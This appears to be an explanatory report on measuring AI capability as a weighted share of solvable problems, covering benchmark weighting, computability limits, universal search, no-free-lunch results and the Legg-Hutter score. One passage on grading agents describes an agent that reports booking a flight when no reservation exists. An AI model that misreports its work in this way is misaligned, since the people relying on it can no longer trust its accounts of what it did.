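# Measuring AI capability as a share of all solvable problems, and what benchmarks measure instead

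## What the share of solvable problems would measure

The solved share of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the weighted fraction of a stated set of problems that the system solves, under a stated rule for what counts as solving one. It ranges from 0, if the system solves none of the problems, to 1, if it solves them all. The most ambitious version includes every problem that some machine could solve in principle, so a share of 1 would be the most that computation allows.

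People want such a number because they want to know how far AI has come, and the tests now in use have no common end point. One milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with the breadth of ability of a person. Burnell and Kelly (2026) argue in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that it is difficult to know how close AGI is because the field lacks empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence in machines. In an older attempt to track progress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, began a public record in 2017 of which kinds of problem machine learning had solved well, which it was close to solving and which remained exceptionally hard.

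A solved share would reduce a record of that sort to one figure. It would also have a different endpoint from AGI. A scale that ends at human ability gives every system beyond that point the same score, but a system that outperforms every human may still be far from solving every solvable problem.

### The formula

For a system $A$, the solved share is

$$F(A) = \sum_{p} w(p)\, s(A,p), \qquad \text{where } \sum_{p} w(p) = 1.$$

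The sum runs over every problem $p$ in the set. The weight $w(p)$ is how much problem $p$ counts, and $s(A,p)$ is 1 if the system solves $p$ and 0 if it does not. Since the weights add up to 1, a system that solves everything scores 1.

Anyone calculating this share has to decide four things that are not facts about the system: which problems belong to the set, how much weight each one gets, what counts as solving one, and which ones to test.

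The rule that assigns the weights is the *weighting*, and changing it can greatly change the result. Suppose the three problems are adding up a shopping bill, translating a letter, and finding the fault in a car engine. An office manager might weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A system that can do the first two but not the third then has a solved share of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A garage owner might choose 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the same system's share to 0.2. Neither of them has made a mistake. Equal weights don't solve this, because the result still depends on how someone divides up the problems. Splitting translation into separate problems for French, German and Spanish, all of which the system can translate, raises its equally weighted share from two thirds to four fifths.

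This measure is a special case of a more general formula in *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems. The formula multiplies the probability of each problem by the system's expected result on it, then adds up the products. Results can be any kind of number, so if they run from 0 to 1 on one problem and from 0 to 10,000 on another, the second dominates the total. Allowing only 0 and 1 prevents this, but gives no credit for partial solutions.

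Hernández-Orallo lists two alternatives to averaging a system's results over the set, which are to take its worst result or its best. If each problem is marked 0 or 1, the worst result stays at 0 until the system solves every problem, and the best becomes 1 as soon as it solves any. An average is preferable here because neither alternative would be much use for following progress.

### Problems, instances and solvability

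In computer science, a *problem* usually means a family of questions of the same form, and each question in the family is an *instance*. For example, "Is $n$ a prime number?" is a problem, and "Is 91 a prime number?" is an instance of it. Adding up a shopping bill is also a problem, with infinitely many instances, one for every possible bill.

A yes/no problem is *solvable*, or decidable, if some program gives the right answer to every instance after finitely many steps. The question about primes is solvable because a program can divide $n$ by each smaller number from 2 upwards and will always finish. The definition sets no limit on how long this takes, so a solvable problem may be far beyond any computer anyone will ever build. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some precisely stated problems have no program that works for every instance, and a count of solvable problems excludes these.

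The definition is informative only for whole problems. Any single yes/no instance meets it trivially, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. The share of solvable *problems* that a system solves is therefore a different quantity from the share of *questions* it answers correctly, even though both are percentages.

A system solves a whole problem only if it solves all of the problem's infinitely many instances. If a program is simple enough, a person can read the code and prove that it does. Hernández-Orallo calls this white-box evaluation, and mentions English draughts (checkers), which Jonathan Schaeffer solved, as a game that can be analyzed this way. Complex AI systems are too unpredictable for this method, so testers fall back on black-box evaluation, which means giving the system instances of the problem and observing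 its responses.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes as its running example. Mazes vary in width, height, wall layout and goal position, and some variants may come up more often than others. The system scores 1 for each attempt in which it reaches the goal in time and 0 otherwise, and its success rate is the average of these scores. The solved share is calculated the same way, but over different problems instead of instances of one problem.

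Someone still has to decide what success rate counts as solving mazes. Burden illustrates the difficulty by imagining that Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov, could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. It would score 0 at chess under a rule that requires success on every instance, while an average over many games would give it a good score and hide the weakness.

### What counts as solved, and what is doing the solving

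The rule for success on a single instance is easy to write for an addition problem, but other tasks can be scored in more than one way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent (an AI system that works through many steps using tools) that has to book a flight. The agent may finish with a message that it has booked the flight when the database contains no reservation. A grader, the logic that scores the attempt, would give 1 if it went by the message and 0 if it went by the database. The same system may also pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so the rule has to state how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed.

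$A$ is also loosely defined. A language model on its own only takes in text and puts out text. During a test it runs inside a *harness*, the software that provides its tools, memory handling, prompts and limits. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The harness can change the score, as a calculator, an open textbook or an extra hour can in an exam. A solved share therefore belongs to a model in a particular harness, and two published figures for the same model may be for different systems.

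### A benchmark score is a solved share of a short list

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task is an *item*, and a *suite* is a group of benchmarks reported together.

Other sources use these terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a "benchmark". Anthropic uses "problem" for what this report calls an item. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a task as a particular specification of a problem, typically a mapping from inputs to outputs.

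Benchmarks exist because nobody can test a system on everything. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as proxies: testing every possible input is infeasible, so a sufficiently representative set of examples has to stand in for the rest. Put into the formula, a benchmark swaps the set of all solvable problems for a list of $N$ items, gives each the weight $1/N$, and leaves $s$ to a fixed grader:

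$$F(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(A,i).$$

If a benchmark has 500 items and the system solves 400 of them, then $F(A) = 400 \times \tfrac{1}{500} = 0.8$, or 80%. The usual benchmark percentage is thus a share of problems solved, and it is exact for that run of the test. The benchmark's builders chose the items and the grader, and the items are weighted equally by custom. The score is easy to get because the system attempts every item, so the tested sample is the whole set.

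The score applies only to the items on the list. Suppose a system solves 400 of 500 items, which belong to a longer list of 10,000, and nobody has tested the other 9,500. Its share of the longer list could be anywhere from 4%, if it fails every untested item, to 99%, if it solves them all. As the longer list grows, these limits approach 0% and 100%. To claim a narrower range, a tester needs some reason to believe that the 500 resemble the rest. Drawing them at random from the longer list would provide one, leaving only sampling error.

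*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators often report a single figure and may not make clear which one they mean. Even generalized accuracy is much narrower than a share of all solvable problems, since it covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

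A score of 80% means little unless we know what the test items were like. Burden grants that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test, but if the items were trivially easy, neither may be any good. Replacing some hard items with easy ones also raises the score, even though the system hasn't changed. Burden would rather report a measure that doesn't change with the mix of items, such as the largest maze a system can reliably solve. He concedes that this is harder, because the tester has to understand what makes one maze more demanding than another. Testers can calculate a solved share without that understanding, which makes it easier to produce but less informative.

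A pocket calculator would score 100% on a benchmark of 500 long multiplications and beat nearly every human. Aspen Digital (2025) uses the calculator to warn against inferring general ability from a high score, since being good at arithmetic does not make it smarter than people. A benchmark's subject label is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. Aspen Digital notes that one chemistry benchmark might measure predictions of chemical models, while another might be a questionnaire about lab safety.

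The score also depends on who picks the problems. Hernández-Orallo notes that research teams often choose the problems used to evaluate their own method, and that their choice can favour the method's strengths so heavily that the supposed average is really a best case. The average is still calculated correctly, but over a set of problems the system is good at.

Suites add another layer of weighting, usually without comment. Suppose a suite combines the 500-item benchmark with a 50-item one and reports the plain average of the two scores. Each item in the smaller benchmark then counts ten times as much as each item in the larger one. A system that solves 400 of the 500 items and 10 of the 50 scores 80% and 20%, for a suite average of 50%. But it has solved 410 of the 550 items, or about 75%. Both figures are correct measures of the share solved, but they weight the items differently.

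The nearest formal proposal to a share of all solvable problems is the Legg-Hutter score from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use the score to make their discussion of AGI and systems beyond it somewhat more formal, though they do not mean it literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest including only tasks of current and future human interest, which someone would then have to list.

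## Which problems count as solvable, and how much each counts

Measuring capability as a share of all solvable problems requires defining the set of solvable problems and giving each one a weight. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot do, defines the set exactly, but no program can list its members. The set is also infinite, so the problems can't all have the same weight.

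### The halting problem

The best-known unsolvable problem is the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. For many programs this is hard to tell. One example is a program that tests the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which was open in August 2026. The conjecture is that for every whole number $n$ above 2, the fraction $4/n$ is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For example, $4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20$. Each $n$ leaves only finitely many combinations to check, so a short program can try $n = 3, 4, 5$ and so on, and stop at the first $n$ for which no such sum exists. This program stops exactly when the conjecture is false, so anyone with a general method for the halting problem could use it to settle the conjecture.

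There is no such method. To see why, suppose that a program $H$ solves the halting problem. Given any program and any input, $H$ always finishes, and it correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever". We can then use $H$ to build another program, $D$, which takes the code of a program $P$ as its input:

1. $D$ runs $H$ to find out whether $P$ stops when its input is its own code.
2. If $H$ prints "stops", $D$ goes into an endless loop.
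3. If $H$ prints "runs forever", $D$ stops.

When $D$ receives its own code as input, it loops forever if $H$ prints "stops" and stops if $H$ prints "runs forever". Either way $H$ is wrong about $D$, so $H$ cannot exist.

The proof shows that no single program can be right about every case, but it doesn't show that any particular case is unsolvable. Any single yes/no question is trivially solvable, because either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no will be right about it.

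By the textbook definition, any finite set of yes/no questions is solvable, however hard the questions are, because a program that looks up the correct answers in a table counts as a solution. Such a program exists even for the halting problem, if the problem is limited to a billion pairs of programs and inputs. Only problems with infinitely many instances can be undecidable. The definition therefore can't help a tester decide which questions are fair to include in a finite benchmark.

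### No program can list every solvable problem

Instances are pieces of text, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program that decides a yes/no problem must finish on every number and print "yes" or "no". To calculate a share of all solvable problems, a tester would like a computer to list such programs, $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$, with at least one for every solvable problem.

No such list is possible, and the proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. Write out the answers that the listed programs give, and add a program $D$ whose answers are the opposite of those on the diagonal:

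| Program | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| $P_2$ | no | **no** | yes | no |
| $P_3$ | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| $P_4$ | no | yes | no | **no** |
| $D$ | no | yes | no | yes |

Given instance $n$, $D$ generates the list up to $P_n$, runs $P_n$ on instance $n$ and reverses its answer. Every program on the list always finishes, so $D$ does too, and the problem it decides is solvable. But $D$'s answer differs from that of every $P_n$ on instance $n$, so no program on the list decides the same problem as $D$. Adding $D$ doesn't complete the list, because the same argument applies to the longer list and produces another missing problem.

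A list of every program, starting with the shortest, would cover all the solvable problems, but it would also include programs that never finish on some inputs. The tester would have to remove those. No computer can do that, because the result would be the list we have just shown to be impossible.

Many different programs can decide the same problem, so a tester who wants to count each problem once has to recognise duplicates. No program can do this in general. Take any program $M$, and let $Q$ be a program that prints "yes" on instance $n$ if $M$ stops within $n$ steps and "no" otherwise. $Q$ always finishes, and $M$ never stops exactly when $Q$ gives the same answers as a program that always prints "no". A reliable test for duplicates would therefore solve the halting problem.

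So the denominator of the solved share is a well-defined set, but no one can list it, even with unlimited computing time. A tester has to choose part of it.

### With unlimited time, the share is trivially full

A problem counts as solvable no matter how long it takes to solve. If the system being tested has no time limit either, it can get a full score without any intelligence. For example, if a tester states each yes/no problem by providing a program that decides it, the system only has to run the program and wait for the answer.

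Other problems come with a way to check an answer but not a way to find one. For example, division quickly confirms a proposed factor of a large number, even when finding one is slow. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method, now called *universal search*, that works on every problem of this kind.

Universal search tries all possible programs and gives more time to the shorter ones. The programs are strings of bits in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The search goes in rounds, numbered $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$:

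1. In round $k$, run every program of length $\ell \le k$ on the instance for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps.
2. Check anything that a program prints.
3. If it is a correct answer, print it and stop. If the round produces none, start round $k+1$.

In round 5, for example, a 1-bit program gets 16 steps, a 2-bit program gets 8, and a 5-bit program gets 1.

Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits finds a correct answer in $t$ steps, including the check. The search succeeds, at the latest, in the first round that gives this program $t$ steps. For that round, $2^k < 2 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$. The rule that no program begins another keeps the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all programs to at most 1, a fact called Kraft's inequality, so round $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps in total. All the rounds up to $k$ together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$. Apart from the overhead of switching between programs, this gives

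$$T_{\text{search}} < 4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t.$$

The multiplier $4 \cdot 2^{\ell}$ depends on the length of the successful program but not on the instance. So in theory, universal search is only a constant factor slower than the best program for the job, and no one needs to know what that program is.

In practice the constant is prohibitively large. For a program of 100 bits, $2^{100}$ is about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second would need about 40 billion years to run that many steps, roughly three times the age of the universe, even if the successful program needed only one step. Most useful programs are also far longer than 100 bits, which is only about twelve characters of text.

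With no time limit, though, none of this matters, because universal search finds an answer to every instance that has a checkable one (and runs forever on the rest). A one-page program that runs this search would have a solved share of 1 over all problems with checkable answers, and so would any language model that can run code indefinitely.

To tell systems apart, the share needs a stated budget, and real tests set one in hours, dollars or units of text.

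A budget also avoids the diagonal argument. Suppose the limit is $n^2$ steps for an instance $n$ characters long, and every program has a clock that stops it and prints "no" if it overruns. Every program on the list of these clocked programs finishes, and the list covers every problem solvable within the limit. Diagonalisation still produces a problem the list doesn't cover, but that problem takes more than $n^2$ steps, so the list doesn't need to cover it. The resulting measure is less ambitious, because it is a share of the problems solvable within the limit, not of all solvable problems.

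### Problems whose status is unknown

Sometimes nobody knows whether a problem is solvable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one example, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem is to find one algorithm that can tell whether any given equation made of whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions (including whole numbers). For example, $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the case of fractions is still open.

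The question about fractions was still open when OpenAI released a 62-page proof by one of its models in October 2026. If the proof is correct, no algorithm exists for fractions either. Leech and colleagues pointed out that month that the proof depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had yet confirmed. Until the answer is confirmed, a tester doesn't know whether to count the problem.

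For other problems, the doubt is about how long they take to solve. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. A program can try every combination, so the problem is solvable. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time any method needs on the hardest formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October and released it so that experts could start working out its implications. If the disproof is correct, some problems may be solvable within time limits that researchers had thought far too short.

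These doubts affect real tests, because AI systems now regularly attempt problems that no human has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026.

The research institute Epoch AI has built a benchmark from unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom has collected 1,217 Erdős problems on a website. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 652 of these were still unsolved when Bloom selected those he considered most significant and difficult. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

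Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the count to 5. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", during the benchmark run. But Epoch had metered the run at another model's prices. At Astra's real prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the $300 limit, so it didn't count. With a $500 limit, the same run would have scored 3 out of 68.

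The number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch counts solutions by anyone, human or machine, so the total is not any one model's score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

Epoch asks for a proof or disproof of each conjecture, which is much harder than printing the right word. As Adamczewski and Bloom note, a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, the basic assumptions from which its proofs start. In that case neither a proof nor a disproof exists, and the item is impossible. Given enough time, universal search would find any proof or disproof that exists, but it would run forever on an independent conjecture.

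Between 17 and 68 of the conjectures can be proved or disproved, so the 17 solved are at least 25% of the solvable ones. The true share is probably close to 25%, since mathematicians know of few naturally occurring questions in number theory that are independent of the usual axioms. Finding the exact share would require solving each remaining conjecture or proving it independent.

An older Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has the same weakness to a much greater degree. Each of its 50 problems asks for an object that a computer can check, such as a counterexample, and some of these objects may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom cite its makers' estimate that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%. Epoch AI has since removed one problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to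 check. The Erdős benchmark avoids this by accepting either a proof or a disproof of each conjecture.

Longer lists are no easier to interpret. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release and claimed results on 372, or 9%. Only 63% of those results were meant to be full solutions, or about 6% of the list. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a 45% success rate. We can't tell what the difference between 45% and 9% means without knowing how hard each list was and how many of its problems have a solution.

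### Equal weights are impossible

Even if we had the full list of solvable problems, we couldn't give each one the same weight, because the list is infinite and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose each problem has weight $c$. If $c$ is 0, the weights add up to 0. If $c$ is greater than 0, any collection of more than $1/c$ problems has a total weight above 1. For example, if each problem has a weight of one billionth, the total for a billion and one problems is more than 1.

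Every weighting therefore favours some problems over others. At most 1,000 problems can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and at most a million can have 0.000001 or more, so the weights must shrink towards zero as the list goes on, whatever its order.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that when a score averages over infinitely many environments, meaning tasks that respond to what an agent does, a finite number of them determine all but a tiny part of the result. For the solved share, this means that some finite set of problems carries 99% of the weight and the infinitely many others split the remaining 1%, so a measure that nominally covers every solvable problem is in effect a long benchmark.

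Hibbard also objects that the weights shrink as programs get longer. Longer programs produce harder environments, which arguably deserve more weight. But with infinitely many environments, the weight has to approach zero as complexity increases. Legg and Hutter accept this and deliberately give simpler environments more weight. Hibbard would rather limit the size of the environments, which makes their number finite and lets the harder ones count for more. The choice of limit then also affects the score.

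Even a short list with equal weights can favour some subjects. Epoch gives each of its 68 conjectures a weight of $1/68$, and gives no weight to the nearly 600 unsolved Erdős problems that Bloom left out. Three of the 68 concern the Hadwiger–Nelson problem of how many colours it takes to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. A proof that the answer is 6 would also disprove the other two conjectures, so a single discovery could earn 3 out of 68, more than GPT-6 Astra scored on the whole benchmark. Another seven conjectures are about Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum. Adamczewski and Bloom grant that one insight might settle all seven, though they would find that very surprising.

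### Counting in order doesn't help

Mathematicians do have a way of saying that half of all whole numbers are even, despite there being infinitely many. They count the even numbers among the first $N$ and see what the fraction approaches as $N$ grows. The result is the *natural density* of the set:

$$d(S) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{\text{number of members of } S \text{ among the first } N}{N}.$$

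For the even numbers, in the usual order, the density is $1/2$. But suppose we list two odd numbers for each even one:

$$1, 3, 2, \quad 5, 7, 4, \quad 9, 11, 6, \quad 13, 15, 8, \dots$$

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the even numbers now have a density of $1/3$. If we list 99 odd numbers for each even one, the density drops to $1/100$, because density depends on the order of the list as well as on the set.

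Some sets have no density, even in the usual order. For example, 11% of the numbers up to 99 start with the digit 1. Up to 199 it is 56%, and up to 999 it is 11% again. The set of such numbers has no density because the fraction keeps rising and falling like this instead of approaching a single value.

Unlike whole numbers, solvable problems have no familiar order that most people would accept as the right one. We might rank them by the length of the shortest program that decides each one, but the ranking would change with the programming language. Density would also be a poor measure of progress. Any finite set has a density of zero, so a system that had solved exactly a billion problems would score the same as one that had solved none.

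A theorem that Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov published in 2006 shows how misleading a density can be. They proved that, for one standard type of machine, the halting problem is decidable on almost all programs. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape that has a left end but extends forever to the right. A program is a table that specifies, for each internal state and each symbol the machine may read, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. "Almost all" means that a single method settles the halting question for a fraction of the $n$-state programs that approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

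The method works because most of these programs crash almost immediately. If $n$ is large, a randomly chosen instruction nearly always puts the machine into a state it hasn't been in before. The next instruction is then also a fresh random choice, so the machine is equally likely to move left or right. A random walk of this kind eventually reaches any given point with probability 1. The machine starts at the left end of its tape, so it eventually falls off, and half of all programs do so on their first move.

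Hamkins and Miasnikov run the program until it falls off the tape, halts or repeats a state. The first two outcomes settle whether it halts. The third leaves this open, but becomes rarer as $n$ grows.

The halting problem is still undecidable as a whole, and the programs left out include all the difficult ones. The result also depends on how the programs are counted. The argument relies on the machine's head falling off the left end of the tape, so it fails if the tape has no left end.

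It's also easy to design a language that produces whatever fraction we like. For example, we can add ten bits to the start of every program in any programming language. If all ten are 1, the computer runs the rest as usual, and otherwise it stops at once. The new language can express everything the old one could, but 1,023 out of every 1,024 programs now stop immediately, so always answering "it halts" gets at least 99.9% of the halting questions right.

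### Averaging over everything makes all systems equal

If we limit the size of the problems, the set is finite and we can weight them all equally. For a large class of tasks, equal weights give every system the same score. The best-known result of this kind is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. In Hibbard's summary, all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite environments.

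In a small example, there are three boxes, and each either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes and succeeds by finding at least one prize. Ann always opens boxes 1 and 2. Ben opens box 1, then opens box 2 if the first was empty and box 3 if it had a prize. Each fails only when boxes 1 and 2 are both empty, which happens in two of the eight arrangements, so each succeeds in six.

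No cleverer strategy would do better. Whatever a player has seen so far, each unopened box contains a prize in exactly half of the remaining possible arrangements, so earlier results don't help the player choose the next box.

The theorem assumes that all the arrangements count equally and that the searcher never looks in the same place twice, because a searcher who wastes looks on repeats does worse. It also measures performance by the number of places searched, ignoring how much thinking went into choosing them.

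Hibbard proves a similar result for agents that earn rewards. His environments are machines with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left. This condition replaces the rule against repeated looks. If all machines with the same number of states have the same weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, for example, every agent scores $1/2$, including one that acts at random.

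The proof pairs up the machines. If one machine gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the full set also includes a machine that is identical except that it gives 0 for that action in that state. An agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches that state, so it behaves the same in both. It never returns to the state, so it can't use what it learns there on a later visit. If it takes the action, it gets a reward of 1 in the first machine and 0 in the second.

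AI systems can still differ in how well they do things people care about, because in our world the past helps predict the future. Across the full set of possible environments, the past gives no information about the future, so intelligence gives an agent no advantage. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. The weights must therefore contain assumptions about what the world is like, because a score without them can't distinguish a good system from a bad one.

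### No program predicts every sequence

A full score may be out of reach even with unlimited time. In 2006 Shane Legg, one of the two researchers behind the Legg-Hutter score, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s so far and predict the next bit. He showed that every such program fails on some sequence that another program can generate.

To build the sequence, we run the predictor and write down the opposite of each guess. Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. It guesses 0, so we write 1. It then guesses 1, so we write 0. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and the predictor is wrong every time. A different program could easily predict this sequence, but for any program, the same construction gives a sequence that the program always gets wrong.

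Universal search avoids this difficulty because it can check an answer before returning it, while a predictor must guess each bit before seeing it. So if the set of problems includes predicting every sequence that a program can generate, and each of these problems has positive weight, no program can reach a solved share of 1.

However, the shortfall can be as small as we like, because some finite set of sequences carries nearly all the weight, and a program can learn to predict any finite set of them. But that program may have to be long. A sequence that a predictor fails to predict can be generated with only slightly more code than the predictor, by running the predictor and adding one instruction to reverse each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore be at least roughly $n$ bits long. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors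 are necessarily complex.

### Different weights can reverse a ranking

Weights matter just as much in an ordinary comparison of two systems. Suppose system A solves 90% of the problems in family X and 10% of those in family Y, while system B solves 50% of each.

| System | Family X | Family Y | Share with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Share with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 34% |
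| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a weight of 0.8 on X and 0.2 on Y, A's share is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and A is well ahead. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, its share is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$, and B is ahead. The two systems tie at equal weights. More testing wouldn't settle which is better, because nobody disputes the results, only how much X and Y matter.

The Erdős problems raised this issue before Epoch built its benchmark. In January 2026, a database of AI attempts put the success rate at 1–2%, with the successes clustered among the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026). A count that treats all Erdős problems alike would rank a system that solved many obscure problems above one that solved a few famous ones. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark partly because the problems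 vary hugely in difficulty and importance. His selection of 68 problems replaces equal weighting with his own, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a very personal and subjective judgement".

If one system does at least as well as another on every family and better on some, it comes out ahead whatever the weights, as long as every family has some weight. For example, a system that solved 90% of X and 60% of Y would always beat B. Its lead would still depend on the weights, ranging from just over 10 percentage points if nearly all the weight were on Y to just under 40 if nearly all of it were on X.

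## An average over all computable tasks: the Legg-Hutter score

The Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence*, weights tasks only by how simple they are to describe, and simpler tasks count more. Some such rule is necessary because equal weights are impossible over an infinite set of tasks.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a number called the *reward*, and the agent then picks an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so a tester can set almost any task by deciding what earns reward.

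One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 or 0. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess 1. But nobody tells the player whether the coins are fair. If they are heavily biased towards heads, 2 is a better guess, and a good player will notice this after several rounds.

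The *value* $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to earn in environment $\mu$:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance events such as coin tosses. The rounds go on forever, so the total could be infinite. Legg and Hutter prevent this by allowing only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The coin game would qualify if its prizes shrank to $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on.

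The usual alternative is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose the rate. At 5% a round, for example, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't depend on such a choice.

### Simpler environments count for more

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A list of the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will print it.

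A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In theory, the language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and Legg and Hutter call the chosen one the *reference machine*.

An environment can also be written as a program, so it has a complexity $K(\mu)$. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

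where $E$ is the set of all computable environments that pay out at most 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. At 10 bits the weight is $1/1024$, and at 20 bits it is about one millionth.

The shrinking weights keep the infinite sum finite. No program in the reference machine's language is the beginning of another, and each environment contributes only its shortest program, so by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1. An agent's value in each environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1.

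Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and then 58. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer because it follows the simpler rule. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

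Specialized systems do badly on this measure. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, so even perfect chess would add almost nothing to a score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation. The basic program can't play chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

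### Reward earned while learning

The Legg-Hutter score adds up the rewards an agent receives, including those it receives while learning what to do, whereas a solved share counts the problems a system can solve. One environment in *Universal Intelligence* gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down". Suppose one agent starts alternating in round 3 and another in round 5, and neither has received any reward before then. The first receives a total of $1/8 + 1/16 + \dots = 1/4$, and the second receives $1/32 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/16$. A solved share could count the environment as solved by both agents, since both play perfectly once they start alternating, but the faster learner receives four times as much reward.

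Unlike a solved share, a Legg-Hutter score can't reach 0 or 1. Some environments with positive weight give no reward whatever the agent does, so even the best possible agent scores below 1. Others give every agent the maximum reward, so even the worst possible agent scores above 0. A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret unless we know the highest and lowest possible scores.

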